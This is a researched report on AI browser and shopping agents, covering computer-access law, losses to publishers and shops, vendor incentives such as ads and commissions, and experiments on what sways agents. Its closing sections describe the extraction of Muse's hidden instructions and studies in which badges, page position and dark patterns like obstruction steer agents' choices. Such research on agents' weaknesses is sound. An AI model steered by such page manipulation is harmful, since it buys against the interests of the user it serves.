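The August ruling gives much less protection to an agent whose browser runs in a data centre. When Muse visits a shop, a machine that Meta runs contacts the shop's server, so Meta could not rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. The agent is still a tool, but Meta is a company and can be the "whoever" that accesses a computer. If a court found that Meta had accessed the shop's server, Power Ventures would apply, and Meta would probably lose its authorisation once the shop told it to stop. The panel did not decide whether a vendor's control over an agent could amount to entering a site's servers.

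The older Cablevision case supports the vendors. Cablevision's customers recorded television programmes on the company's equipment instead of on a box at home, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. By the same reasoning, someone who tells Muse to buy earbuds might be the one visiting the shop, wherever the browser runs. But Cablevision was about copyright, and its customers chose each programme to record, while an agent's user may not know which shops the agent will visit.

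Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent is carrying out, rather than where the browser is located. If the task is the user's, courts should presume that the vendor has the same authorisation as the user. The site operator could overcome this presumption by showing that the vendor had used the visit for its own purposes, for instance by using a customer's login to collect prices for another product. Wu draws on Oracle v. Rimini Street, which concerned a company that used an automated method to download Oracle's files for Oracle's licensed customers. The method broke Oracle's terms, but the Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California law because the company had permission to take the files.

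Applied to an agent that does only what its user asked, after the site operator has told the vendor to stop, the three approaches would probably lead to these results:

| Approach | Agent in the user's browser | Agent on the vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chesney: did the site operator authorise the vendor? | Vendor likely to be liable | Vendor likely to be liable |
| Ninth Circuit: who accesses the site? | The user, so the vendor is unlikely to be liable | Undecided; the vendor is at greater risk |
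| Wu: whose errand is it? | The user's, so the vendor shares the user's authorisation | Same result |

Wu's test would stop vendors from gaining legal protection just by moving the browser to a different machine. Its weakness is that the site operator never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the operator can examine the requests it receives and get the rest from the vendor during a lawsuit, but this would be slow and expensive for a small site. No court has adopted the test, and Power Ventures would be a serious obstacle to it in the Ninth Circuit.

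The question affects most of the agent traffic that sites now receive. Muse alone accounts for more than half of that traffic, and it does not use the design that the ruling protects.

### What users risk

The court treated the user as the visitor, which protected Perplexity but made the user's own legal position more important. A criminal case against someone who used an agent to buy earbuds seems very unlikely. The customer has a valid account and password, and under Van Buren, breaking a rule about how to use a system is not normally the same as breaking into it. Wu argues that a ban on agents is a rule about use, because the customer can still enter and the ban restricts only their choice of software.

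The law remains somewhat uncertain because the Supreme Court did not decide in Van Buren whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too. Amazon's August 2025 barrier was technical, but it targeted Comet and left customers' passwords working. A site operator could argue that a customer who knowingly gets around such a barrier no longer has authorisation. Goldman raises the possibility of CFAA, California and other claims against users.

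Breach of contract is the more realistic risk. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who direct agents in ways it prohibits, and it can do so without going to court. Wu found no sign in the case record that it had done this to anyone using the Assistant. Amazon probably has little wish to punish people who are trying to buy from it, but the power to close accounts gives it a way to discourage the use of agents it cannot reliably detect. A customer whose long-held account is closed could lose far more than the agent saved them.

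Goldman worries that if more sites set such conditions, people would have to check for permission before each visit or risk unknowingly breaking a contract. He also recognises that operators need the power to refuse hostile visitors, and sees no easy way to grant it without some operators abusing it.

Users may also have to pay for an agent's mistakes. US agency law, which governs when one party acts for another, has generally treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $50 and it orders earbuds for $52, the shop can reasonably treat the order as the user's, since the shop never saw the limit. The user could return the earbuds if the shop allows it, or try to recover the loss from the agent's vendor. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a vendor would be liable for such a mistake.

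## What agent visits do to advertising and publishing income

Perplexity told the court that Amazon was protecting its advertising business. News sites and other publishers have more at stake, because many of them sell little except people's attention. When an agent reads an article for someone, the publisher has paid to produce it but may earn nothing from the visit.

### One article and two readers

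If a publisher receives $5 per thousand ad impressions, it earns 1.5 cents when a person opens a free article with three ads. That person may also open a second article, join a mailing list or eventually subscribe.

When a user asks an agent a question, the agent may find the answer in a publisher's article. If the agent's software fetches only the text, it never requests the ads, so the publisher has no ad impressions to sell from that visit. If the agent uses a full browser, the ads load with the article and advertisers may pay for them, even though the user sees only the agent's answer.

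In the simplest case, advertisers pay nothing for the agent's visit. The publisher then needs some other payment, p, to earn as much as it would from a person. A human visit is worth a × CPM / 1000, where a is the number of ads on the page. If r is the chance that the person visits the page after reading the agent's answer, the publisher can still expect r times that amount, and the payment has to cover the rest:

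p = (1 − r) × a × CPM / 1000

With three ads, a $5 CPM and r = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 3 × $5 / 1000, or 1.35 cents. A million such visits would have to bring in $13,500. These figures are only illustrative, and the price of advertising affects the result more than the exact value of r when few people visit afterwards:

| CPM, with three ads per page | Nobody visits afterwards | One in ten visits | Half visit |
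|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.60 cents | 0.54 cents | 0.30 cents |
| $5 | 1.50 cents | 1.35 cents | 0.75 cents |
| $20 | 6.00 cents | 5.40 cents | 3.00 cents |

The formula assumes that each agent visit replaces one human visit, but an agent may open far more pages than a person would. If it opens ten articles to answer a question and the person would have read two, only a fifth of its visits replace a human one. If s is that share, the break-even price is (s − r) × a × CPM / 1000. With s = 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, the price falls to 0.15 cents. If r is larger than s, because the agent leads people to articles they would never have found, the publisher gains from agent visits even without payment.

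The formula also omits income that doesn't come from ads on the page. If one human visit in a thousand leads to a subscription worth $100 in total, each visit brings in an average of 10 cents from subscriptions, and the break-even price rises from 1.35 cents to 10.35 cents. Publishers also learn from visits what their readers like, which helps them sell advertising. A reader who often sees a newspaper's name may later go straight to its site. Both benefits are hard to price per visit.

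### Advertisements that only an agent loads

Advertisers don't intend to pay for ads that no person could see. In the US, the Media Rating Council, an industry body that sets measurement standards, classifies bot visits as invalid traffic. Measurement companies try to remove these visits from the count before the advertiser pays, and may arrange a credit if they find them later. They rely on much the same clues as site operators, so they probably also miss more agents running on users' own computers than on vendors' servers.

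*State of the Bots* (2025), by TollBit, which sells publishers a system for charging bots, observed that AI browsers such as Comet appear in a site's records as Chrome and load its ads. The names agents give are also little help in identifying them, because few agents prove who sent them. Lagonsin's *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (2026) reported that Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention company, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it recorded between July and September 2026.

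Many sites don't filter out even simple bots. DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). An advertising company may still discard the ad impressions from such visits, but the site operator has not blocked the bots first.

Advertisers also check whether an ad was viewable, which for an ordinary display ad usually means that at least half of it was on the screen for one second. A browser in a data centre can pass this test with nobody watching. An agent that reads the accessibility tree without scrolling may fail it, because it loads ads further down the page but never brings them into view. A user who watches a local agent work may see the ad. As of early December 2026, the advertising industry appears to have no agreed rule for agents' impressions.

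In a later 2025 report, TollBit expected agents to make the number of human visitors appear to grow while it was falling. If advertisers cannot tell agents from people, they will eventually pay less for every impression, including those on sites that few agents visit. At Packer's share of about one agent in 300 visitors, a $5 CPM should fall by less than two cents. If one visitor in five were an agent, it should fall to $4. Until prices fall, a publisher that identifies agents and discards their impressions earns less than a rival that doesn't check.

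An agent that clicks on an advertisement can cost the advertiser much more than one that only loads it. At $1 per click, one click costs as much as 200 impressions at $5 per thousand. The advertiser may still consider the click worthwhile if the agent can buy the product.

### What happened when news sites blocked AI bots

The most careful evidence on publishers' traffic is about crawlers. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*. Twenty-four of them used robots.txt to block AI companies' bots, mostly in mid-to-late 2023. Because the sites blocked them at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. They measured how a site's weekly visits changed after it blocked the bots, then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

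This method isolates the effect of blocking only if traffic to both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is plausible, because their traffic moved in parallel before the blocks. Nineteen of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and the other five made only minor changes. Tests with randomly assigned false blocking dates showed no similar drop.

Visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a block, according to two commercial estimates of web traffic. These estimates may include some bots, so part of the fall could have been a drop in bot visits. Zhao and Berman therefore checked the research company Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a panel of US households. Visits by the panel fell by about 6%, but the panel is small and the result is compatible with anything from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. They also tried two other statistical methods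 on the panel data, which gave falls of about 6% and 2%.

The loss was clearest at the largest sites. Sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of a fall. Even at the large sites, the estimates were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, according to PPC Land, so the estimated size of the effect depends a good deal on the data and method.

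Zhao and Berman think chatbots mentioned the blocked sites less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Lost referrals probably explain less of the fall, because chatbots sent publishers few visitors at the time. If Zhao and Berman are right, publishers benefit from AI systems' visits even when nobody clicks a link, and the break-even formula overstates the payment publishers need.

The analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. Comet appeared more than a year later, so the study can't show what happens when a publisher blocks agents. Being mentioned matters less when a person asks an agent to open a particular article than when the agent chooses its own sources, because that person already knows the publication.

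News sites also changed their pages after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of advertising and tracking components grew by about 50% relative to large retail sites, and the number of buttons, forms and other interactive elements by 68%. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers were trying to make up for lost traffic. More ads per page raise the income from each human visit, but they also give people another reason to use an ad blocker or send an agent.

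### Visitors that AI services send back

Publishers have probably lost more visits to search summaries than to agents. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) cites a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a search result 8% of the time when Google showed a summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, since Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle.

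Chatbots do send some people to the sites they use, but not many. They account for 0.1% of human visits in Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites. On Cloudflare's network, Google supplied about 91% of all referrals in October 2026, Claude 0.40% and ChatGPT 0.17%, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). SEOmator, which sells search optimisation tools, also tracks how many pages each company's bots fetch for every visitor the company sends:

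| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Cloudflare calculates these ratios by dividing the number of requests a company makes for web pages by the number of visits that name the company in the Referer header. Browsers can use this header to report where a visitor came from. PPC Land points out that visits from apps often lack it, so the true number of visitors is higher and the ratio lower. In October, most of ChatGPT's links stopped passing on the header. SEOmator could still identify visitors from ChatGPT on its own site by a tag in the links, and their number rose by 48% that month. OpenAI's apparent decline since September, when its ratio was 340, is therefore mostly due to a change in measurement.

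The ratios also mix crawlers that collect training data with software that opens a page for a waiting user. Requests of the second kind made up only 3.9% of AI bots' traffic in October. A training crawler may fetch a thousand pages without replacing a single reader, so these ratios can't be used as r in the break-even formula. They do show that AI companies can change how many visitors they send. Anthropic's ratio improved almost a hundredfold in ten months, as Claude began to include more links to its sources.

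### How much agents themselves have cost publishers

HUMAN Security, which measures agents separately from crawlers, reports in *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) that media sites received 43.5% of the agent requests it observed in July 2026 and shops 42.0%. It was the first month in which media sites received the largest share. HUMAN's customers blocked 17.5% of agent requests that month, nearly twice the share in May. These figures count requests, so they don't show how many articles people would otherwise have read themselves, and they predate Muse.

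No published study appears to have isolated the advertising income that publishers lose to agents, but agents' share of traffic gives a rough upper limit. If every agent visit replaced a human one, and a tenth of users then visited the site themselves, publishers would lose about 0.3% of their advertising income when one visitor in 300 is an agent. HUMAN's figures are higher. An executive there told MediaPost (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*) that about 2% of the traffic the company sees is agentic and half of the total is automated. That is about one agent visit for every 25 human visits, which would put the loss at roughly 3.5%.

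Either loss is small compared with the drop in clicks that Pew found, but it may not stay small. According to HUMAN's annual report, agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, though crawlers collecting training data still made up 67.5% of all AI traffic (Fortune, 2026). A publisher whose readers adopt agents early could also lose several times the average.

### Shops still make the sale

A shop can do better from agents than a publisher can, because an agent that buys earbuds pays the same price as a person. But the shop may lose two other kinds of income. One is from retail media, the sponsored listings that brands pay for to place their products higher in the shop's search results. The other is from unplanned purchases, such as a carrying case suggested at the checkout. An agent told to buy earbuds for under $50 has no reason to add the case.

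Suppose the shop makes $5 on the earbuds when an agent places the order and an average of $6 when a person does, because people also see advertising and make extra purchases. If the shop blocks agents, it comes out ahead only if more than five-sixths of the affected customers return to buy the earbuds themselves. If a person brings in an extra $3 instead of $1, the threshold falls to five-eighths. Amazon is better placed to refuse agents than a small shop selling the same earbuds because it earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024 and has many customers with paid memberships.

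Agents might not eliminate retail media. An agent can open a sponsored listing, and the brand then pays for the click unless the shop or a measurement company discards it. The brand may welcome the click, because the visitor is ready to buy. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much retail media income shops have lost to agents.

Evidence on purchases is also thin. About 2.3% of agents' requests went to checkout pages in 2025, according to HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026). The share was 2.6% in July 2026 and 1.9% in October, although Rijo reports that the number of checkout requests roughly doubled that month. Agents are also busier when people shop more. HUMAN Security recorded a 144.7% rise in agent traffic to shops over the five days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, compared with the previous five days. The checkout share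 rose from under 1% in October 2025 to over 2% during the holiday period.

HUMAN tells retailers that agents are a "high-converting new channel", but an agent can request a checkout page without placing an order. Adobe found that in March 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services were 31% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits, according to figures that Claw Times took from another outlet. But most of these visitors were presumably people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer and so still saw the shop's sponsored listings.

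The 2026 holiday season is the first with Muse. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, had recorded a hundredfold increase in traffic from these agents by mid-October.

### Charging for each page

The most direct replacement for advertising is a charge for every page that an agent or crawler fetches. Cloudflare launched a system for this, Pay Per Crawl, in July 2025. When a bot requests a page, the site replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The bot can accept by repeating the request with that price included, or it can include a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare (2025) later required bots to sign the price to prevent tampering in transit, and gave verified bots a way to find participating sites.

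In July 2026, Cloudflare began turning this system into Pay Per Use. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* explains that a page a bot fetches once may contribute to thousands of answers, while another that it fetches repeatedly may contribute to none. Two AI search firms, Ceramic.ai and You.com, were the first to try Pay Per Use. Ceramic will pay publishers when their content appears in its search results, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Cloudflare does not seem to have published typical prices or total payments for either system.

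Pay Per Use suits search engines, which store and reuse pages. For agents, *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a Cloudflare system that charges for each request before passing it to the publisher. This system is the closest match to the break-even formula, but again there are no public figures on income.

x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, uses the same 402 code and lets software pay without a card. It had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025, as Srinivasan reports. That total covers purchases of every kind. If all of them had been payments of 1.35 cents to publishers, they would have brought in about $1 million, which would not support one large newsroom for long.

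The price itself shouldn't deter many users. An agent that opened 20 articles at 1.35 cents each would add 27 cents to the cost of a task, less than half of GLM-5's model fees per attempt in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Card payments are impractical for such small sums because each can carry a fixed fee of around 30 cents. However, a vendor can combine thousands of page charges into one bill.

Publishers will have more trouble collecting payment, because a charge only works if the site can refuse a visitor that doesn't pay. TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt, and Digiday reported a figure of 42% for ChatGPT-User. Known Agents found that bots obeyed robots.txt 98.5% of the time on the sites it covers, so the problem may be concentrated among certain publishers and bots. Agents in users' own browsers will be harder to charge because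 they are hard to detect.

Competition also limits what publishers can charge. If fifty sites report the same election result and one of them charges for it, an agent can read it on another site. A publisher can charge more for an investigation or a product test that nobody else has, at least until other sites summarise it.

### Licences, subscriptions and commissions

Large publishers have earned more from licences, under which an AI company pays for access to a whole collection of articles. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements in the year to July 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The terms are usually secret, but Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. At an illustrative advertising income of 1.35 cents a visit, the fee would cover 1.5 to 1.9 billion agent visits. That is at least a fifth of the 6.7 billion visits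 the newspaper's site had in 2023, in the traffic data that Zhao and Berman used. The agreement also covers training Amazon's models, so only part of the money is for articles that people would otherwise have read.

A licence doesn't necessarily bring readers back. Digiday reports that click-through rates from AI services to publishers' sites fell even for publishers with licensing deals. Some publishers now block all bots they haven't approved, to strengthen their bargaining position. Reuters and *Time* do this, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026), and Yelp applies a similar rule to agents. A local newspaper has less bargaining power because an AI company can do without it and may not think a separate contract is worth the lawyers' time.

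Subscriptions hold up better at first. When an agent uses a subscriber's login, the publisher keeps the subscription fee and loses only the advertising income. But a subscriber who hasn't opened the newspaper for months may not renew. New subscribers are also harder to find, because most people subscribe after reaching a limit on free articles, and someone whose agent reads for them may never see the offer.

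Sites that review products often earn commissions instead. When a reader clicks a link in a review of earbuds and buys a pair, the shop uses the link to identify who sent the customer and pays the reviewer a share of the sale. At 3%, a $46 pair brings in $1.38, about a hundred times the break-even price of an agent visit. If an agent reads the review and then opens the shop's site directly, the reviewer earns nothing, even though the review led to the sale. Shops and agent vendors could pass the reviewer's code along with the order, but vendors may prefer to keep a commission for themselves or sell advertising inside their assistants.

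### Whether free content shrinks or adapts

A business can lose income while more people use its product, as happened to Tailwind, a company whose free software helps developers design web pages. In January 2026 it laid off 75% of its engineers. Its founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to the free documentation had fallen by 40% since early 2023 because AI coding assistants now wrote the code for developers. Users discovered the company's paid products only through the documentation, and revenue fell by 80%, as Srinivasan recounts. Other causes may have contributed, since revenue fell twice as far as traffic. Coding assistants are not browser agents, but a browser agent that reads a product's instructions for its user could have the same effect.

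Articles with small audiences are the most at risk of becoming unprofitable. Suppose an article costs $500 to produce and earns 1.5 cents from each human visit. It needs about 33,000 readers to break even. If 30% of readers send an agent instead and only a tenth of those later visit the page themselves, it needs about 46,000. An article that would have attracted 40,000 readers goes from a small profit to a loss, while one with a million readers remains profitable. A publisher would therefore probably cut specialised reporting and local news before celebrity stories.

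A publisher that refuses AI companies access can also lose readers, as Zhao and Berman found for crawlers. The Next Web (2026) calls this a trap, because a site wants to appear in AI answers but the same access may let the AI service answer the user directly. Each publisher has a reason to let the bots in even if publishers as a group would earn more by holding out for payment.

There is also some evidence that publishers are adapting. Zhao and Berman found that news publishers' job advertisements for writers and editors did not fall relative to those for other staff after ChatGPT appeared. However, job advertisements measure employment only indirectly, and the full effect of AI summaries may take longer to reach newsrooms. According to Digiday, publishers are starting to treat AI services as a way to distribute their work, and to look for income from being mentioned or cited as well as from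 clicks. This could suit a publisher whose advertisers value being associated with its name, but it is less clear who would pay a site that people know only as a source in an agent's answer.

Much of the free web doesn't depend on advertising. Governments, universities and hobbyists publish for other reasons, and a manufacturer is happy for an agent to read about its earbuds if that leads to a sale. Journalism and independent reviews are harder to fund without advertising, and the most likely response for many publishers is to put more articles behind a login. Srinivasan expects more paywalls and closed services if sites cannot tell which agents to trust. Publishers could then keep their income, but the articles would no longer be free.

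## Whose interests the agent serves

When an agent summarises a newspaper article, the reader sees the summary instead of the page the publisher designed. The agent's vendor wrote the instructions for what the model should look for, what it should leave out and when it should show a link. Control that a site operator loses can therefore pass to the vendor rather than to the reader, and the vendor may have its own reasons to prefer one shop or source over another.

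### What the vendor decides

When a user asks for wireless earbuds for $50 or less, the agent has to decide which shops to search, how many products to compare and which ones to put at the top. The user could specify these things, but most people probably won't, so the agent follows its vendor's defaults.

Some of Muse's defaults have become public. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes shopping instructions that the company Profound says it extracted from Muse on 25 September. Profound sells software that tracks how AI agents treat brands, so it gains if brands worry about this, and Meta may have changed the instructions since. Under these instructions, Muse's first priority should be to save the shopper money. It should drop products that don't match the request, look poor in quality, or cost far more or far less than is normal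 for their type. It should then rank well-known sellers first, and the top five results must come from them.

These rules may well serve the user. A very low price from an unknown shop can be a sign of fraud, and a careful friend might also stick to familiar names. But someone who would try a new brand's $20 earbuds may never hear of them, and probably won't know that Muse removed them.

Muse also searches less widely than its users might assume. By default, its browser checks at most three shops and returns at most ten products, while a second search covers Meta's own catalogue. Profound tested this with 50 prompts from one retail category, all through a single account. On a typical prompt, the catalogue returned about 60 products from 30 sellers, and the browser found four products at two sellers. Muse usually showed six products, four from the browser and two from the catalogue. The sample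 is small, but it suggests that the few shops Muse opens on the web supply most of what users see. Only products from the catalogue can be bought inside the chat.

A shop may filter its products before they reach Muse. According to Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. A Muse user who buys from Walmart is therefore choosing from products filtered by both Walmart and the company behind Muse.

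### Anil Dash's criticism of Atlas

The day after OpenAI released Atlas, the technology writer Anil Dash called it an "anti-web browser" in *ChatGPT's Atlas* (Dash, 2025). Dash reports that when he typed "Taylor Swift showgirl" into the browser, the model wrote a page that looked like search results but had no link to the singer's own website and nothing from the previous two or three weeks. He called Atlas "anti-web" because a user who stayed within its answers would have no way of knowing that the site existed.

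Dash's other main charge concerns the data that ChatGPT can get through its users. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the user's agent, but Dash replied that "you are the agent for ChatGPT". People log in to sites and open private documents that OpenAI's crawlers can't reach. If the assistant is open beside the page, it can read a confidential work document, or a comment that the user typed and never posted. Publishers can block OpenAI's crawlers, but they won't block their own audience, so users in effect give the AI system access to the blocked pages. Dash also objected that setup pushed people to turn on "memories", which let ChatGPT keep information about their browsing.

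Vendors say their agents work for the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) described Atlas as a step towards a "super-assistant that understands your world and helps you achieve your goals". Memories were optional, and Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise that they were "private to your account and under your control". A separate setting, off by default, controlled whether OpenAI could train its models on the pages a user visited. According to the Associated Press, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also written that a personal agent "will work 24/7 on your behalf".

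The complaint about links rests on one person's searches in the browser's first days. OpenAI later let Atlas users make Google their default search engine and made outside links more prominent, before discontinuing the browser. Those changes addressed part of the criticism, but they also show that OpenAI decided how easily users could reach the rest of the web.

The argument about data has continued since Atlas ended, because any agent that reads pages behind a login can pass their contents to its vendor. After deleting a memory, a user can't check what remains on the vendor's servers. Meta has made privacy central to Muse, which Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, calls a major shift for a company built on customer data. Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, and users can opt out of having their conversations train its models. Constantin (2026), in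 *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that the advertising promise is only a policy until Meta releases the version of Muse whose data it cannot read. Until then, Meta could change that policy without changing the product.

### How vendors earn money from agents

A vendor that relies on subscriptions earns the same whichever earbuds its users buy. Advertising and commissions give it a stake in the choice.

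OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for adults in the US on its free plan and cheap Go plan. By August it had launched them in five more countries, including the UK and Japan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Users on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

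In the early test, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views, twelve times the $5 in the earlier example of a publisher's income, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI exec wants advertisers to ditch agencies*. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, although some advertising agencies had just complained of poor results (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026)). The following month, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026).

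OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and it labels ads and keeps them visually separate from the answer. In that promise, OpenAI does not mention which shop an agent opens or which product it puts in the basket, though it may intend the same principle to apply. A reader can ignore a labelled ad beside an answer, but no such label separates advertising from an agent's purchase.

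OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Without leaving ChatGPT, the user moves from an assistant that is supposed to work for them to one that a seller is paying for.

The software developer Manton Reece doubted from the start that good intentions would last, arguing that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads" (Reece, 2026). The way OpenAI selects ads has already become more commercial. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first, and by October its system was interpreting what a user wanted over several messages and running auctions, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. An auction for a separate ad slot needn't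 affect the answer above it, but no independent study appears to have compared the brands ChatGPT recommends in accounts with and without ads, so users have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that ads don't affect answers.

OpenAI has also tried commissions. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy a product inside ChatGPT while the seller paid a small fee. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) described the product results as "organic and unsponsored" and said the fee had no influence on them. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said it did this to improve the user's experience, and it probably did make buying quicker. It also meant a shop that had agreed to pay the fee could rank above one that hadn't.

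Few people used ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). OpenAI removed it on 4 March 2026, five days after announcing a partnership in which Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company (Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*). Purchases moved to retailers' apps and websites (The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*). OpenAI now has a large investor that sells many of the products ChatGPT users ask about, though there is no sign that Amazon's money has affected ChatGPT's recommendations.

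Meta has chosen commissions over ads for Muse. The agent launched without ads and has a free plan and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. In October, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta planned to charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was already the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase was over $200. At an illustrative fee of 3%, a $200 purchase would earn Meta $6, the same as 100 ad views at ChatGPT's early ad price.

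Suppose one shop sells earbuds for $44 and pays the agent's vendor nothing, while another sells the same pair for $46 and pays the vendor 3%. If the user follows the agent's recommendation to buy from the second shop, the user pays $2 more and the vendor earns $1.38. This could happen without a bribe or a dishonest rule if the vendor gave a little extra weight to sellers that have signed up, on the grounds that their checkouts are more reliable. Charging every seller the same percentage would remove this reason to favour one shop, but the vendor would still earn more from a more expensive product.

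The company also needs the income. Osmonbekov reports that Meta spent $2.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter and expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion over the year, with AI servers among the main costs. But *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. A vendor caught steering its users towards worse deals could lose them, which gives it a reason to avoid doing so, at least where someone might detect it.

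### What sways an agent's choice

An agent can choose badly even if its vendor is completely honest, because the layout of a page influences the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a 2025 experiment, measured this by changing where products appeared on a page and which badges, prices and ratings they had. The researchers ran their default prompt in August and again in September. They also tried one prompt that told the agent to ignore position and another that told it to put price first as well. The table converts estimates from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) into the factor by which each change multiplied a product's odds of being the agent's choice, so 1 means no effect:

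| Change to a product's listing | Default, August | Default, September | Ignore position | Ignore position, put price first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 1.41 | 1.93 | 1.52 | 0.81 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 6.67 | 8.87 | 4.40 | 1.33 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Label saying stock is low | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Price 10% higher | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
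| Rating 0.1 higher | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 1.16 |

The "Overall Pick" badge had by far the largest effect. If eight products start with equal chances of being chosen, adding the badge to one raises its chance from 12.5% to 56% under the September default. By the same estimates, a product with the badge could cost about three times as much as an otherwise identical one and still be equally likely to be chosen, if the effect of price holds over so wide a range. Shops award these badges themselves, so an agent that trusts them lets the site operator make part of the user's decision.

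Sponsored labels and low-stock warnings worked against the seller, although under the last two prompts the stock warning's effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An agent that shops this way partly protects its user from advertising and artificial urgency.

A product's position on the page affected whether the agent chose it. Under the September default, a product in the second column had about half the odds of being chosen as one in the fourth. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the top row's advantage but didn't remove it. That advantage had also grown between August and September with the same prompt. If a model update caused the change, a vendor can alter which sellers succeed without intending to.

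When the prompt told the agent to put price first, the badge was worth only about 4% of the price, so a user who says clearly what matters can override much of the page's influence. The instruction also made the agent give ratings much less weight, so its user might end up with cheaper but worse earbuds.

### Advertisements and manipulative design

Researchers have also tested agents with ordinary web ads. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) had Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, search for and book a hotel on an imitation travel site. One version of the site had a text banner, and another had an image-only banner with a clickable button over it.

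In a related study, *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) filled a copy of the Austrian news site TT.com with still and animated banners, videos, cookie notices and paywalls. The agents ignored purely visual invitations to click, and clicked a banner only if its code contained a proper button or an off-screen text label. They also never scrolled beyond two screenfuls. An agent's resistance to an ad may therefore have little to do with judging the ad irrelevant, and could disappear when the advertiser rewrites the code.

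Manipulative design causes more trouble. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds an extra service to the basket, hoping the customer won't notice. The researchers built a set of test sites, TrickyArena, to record how agents respond to such tricks. Obstruction, another common trick, makes an action harder than necessary, for instance by hiding the option to decline behind several screens.

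In *DECEPTICON* (2025), obstruction was the most effective kind of manipulation, even though software doesn't get bored. It worked 97% of the time on agents whose harness marks the elements in a screenshot and 89% of the time on standalone agents. Without the manipulation, leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. Like the agents that stopped scrolling on the news site, these agents may have settled for the first route that seemed to finish the task.

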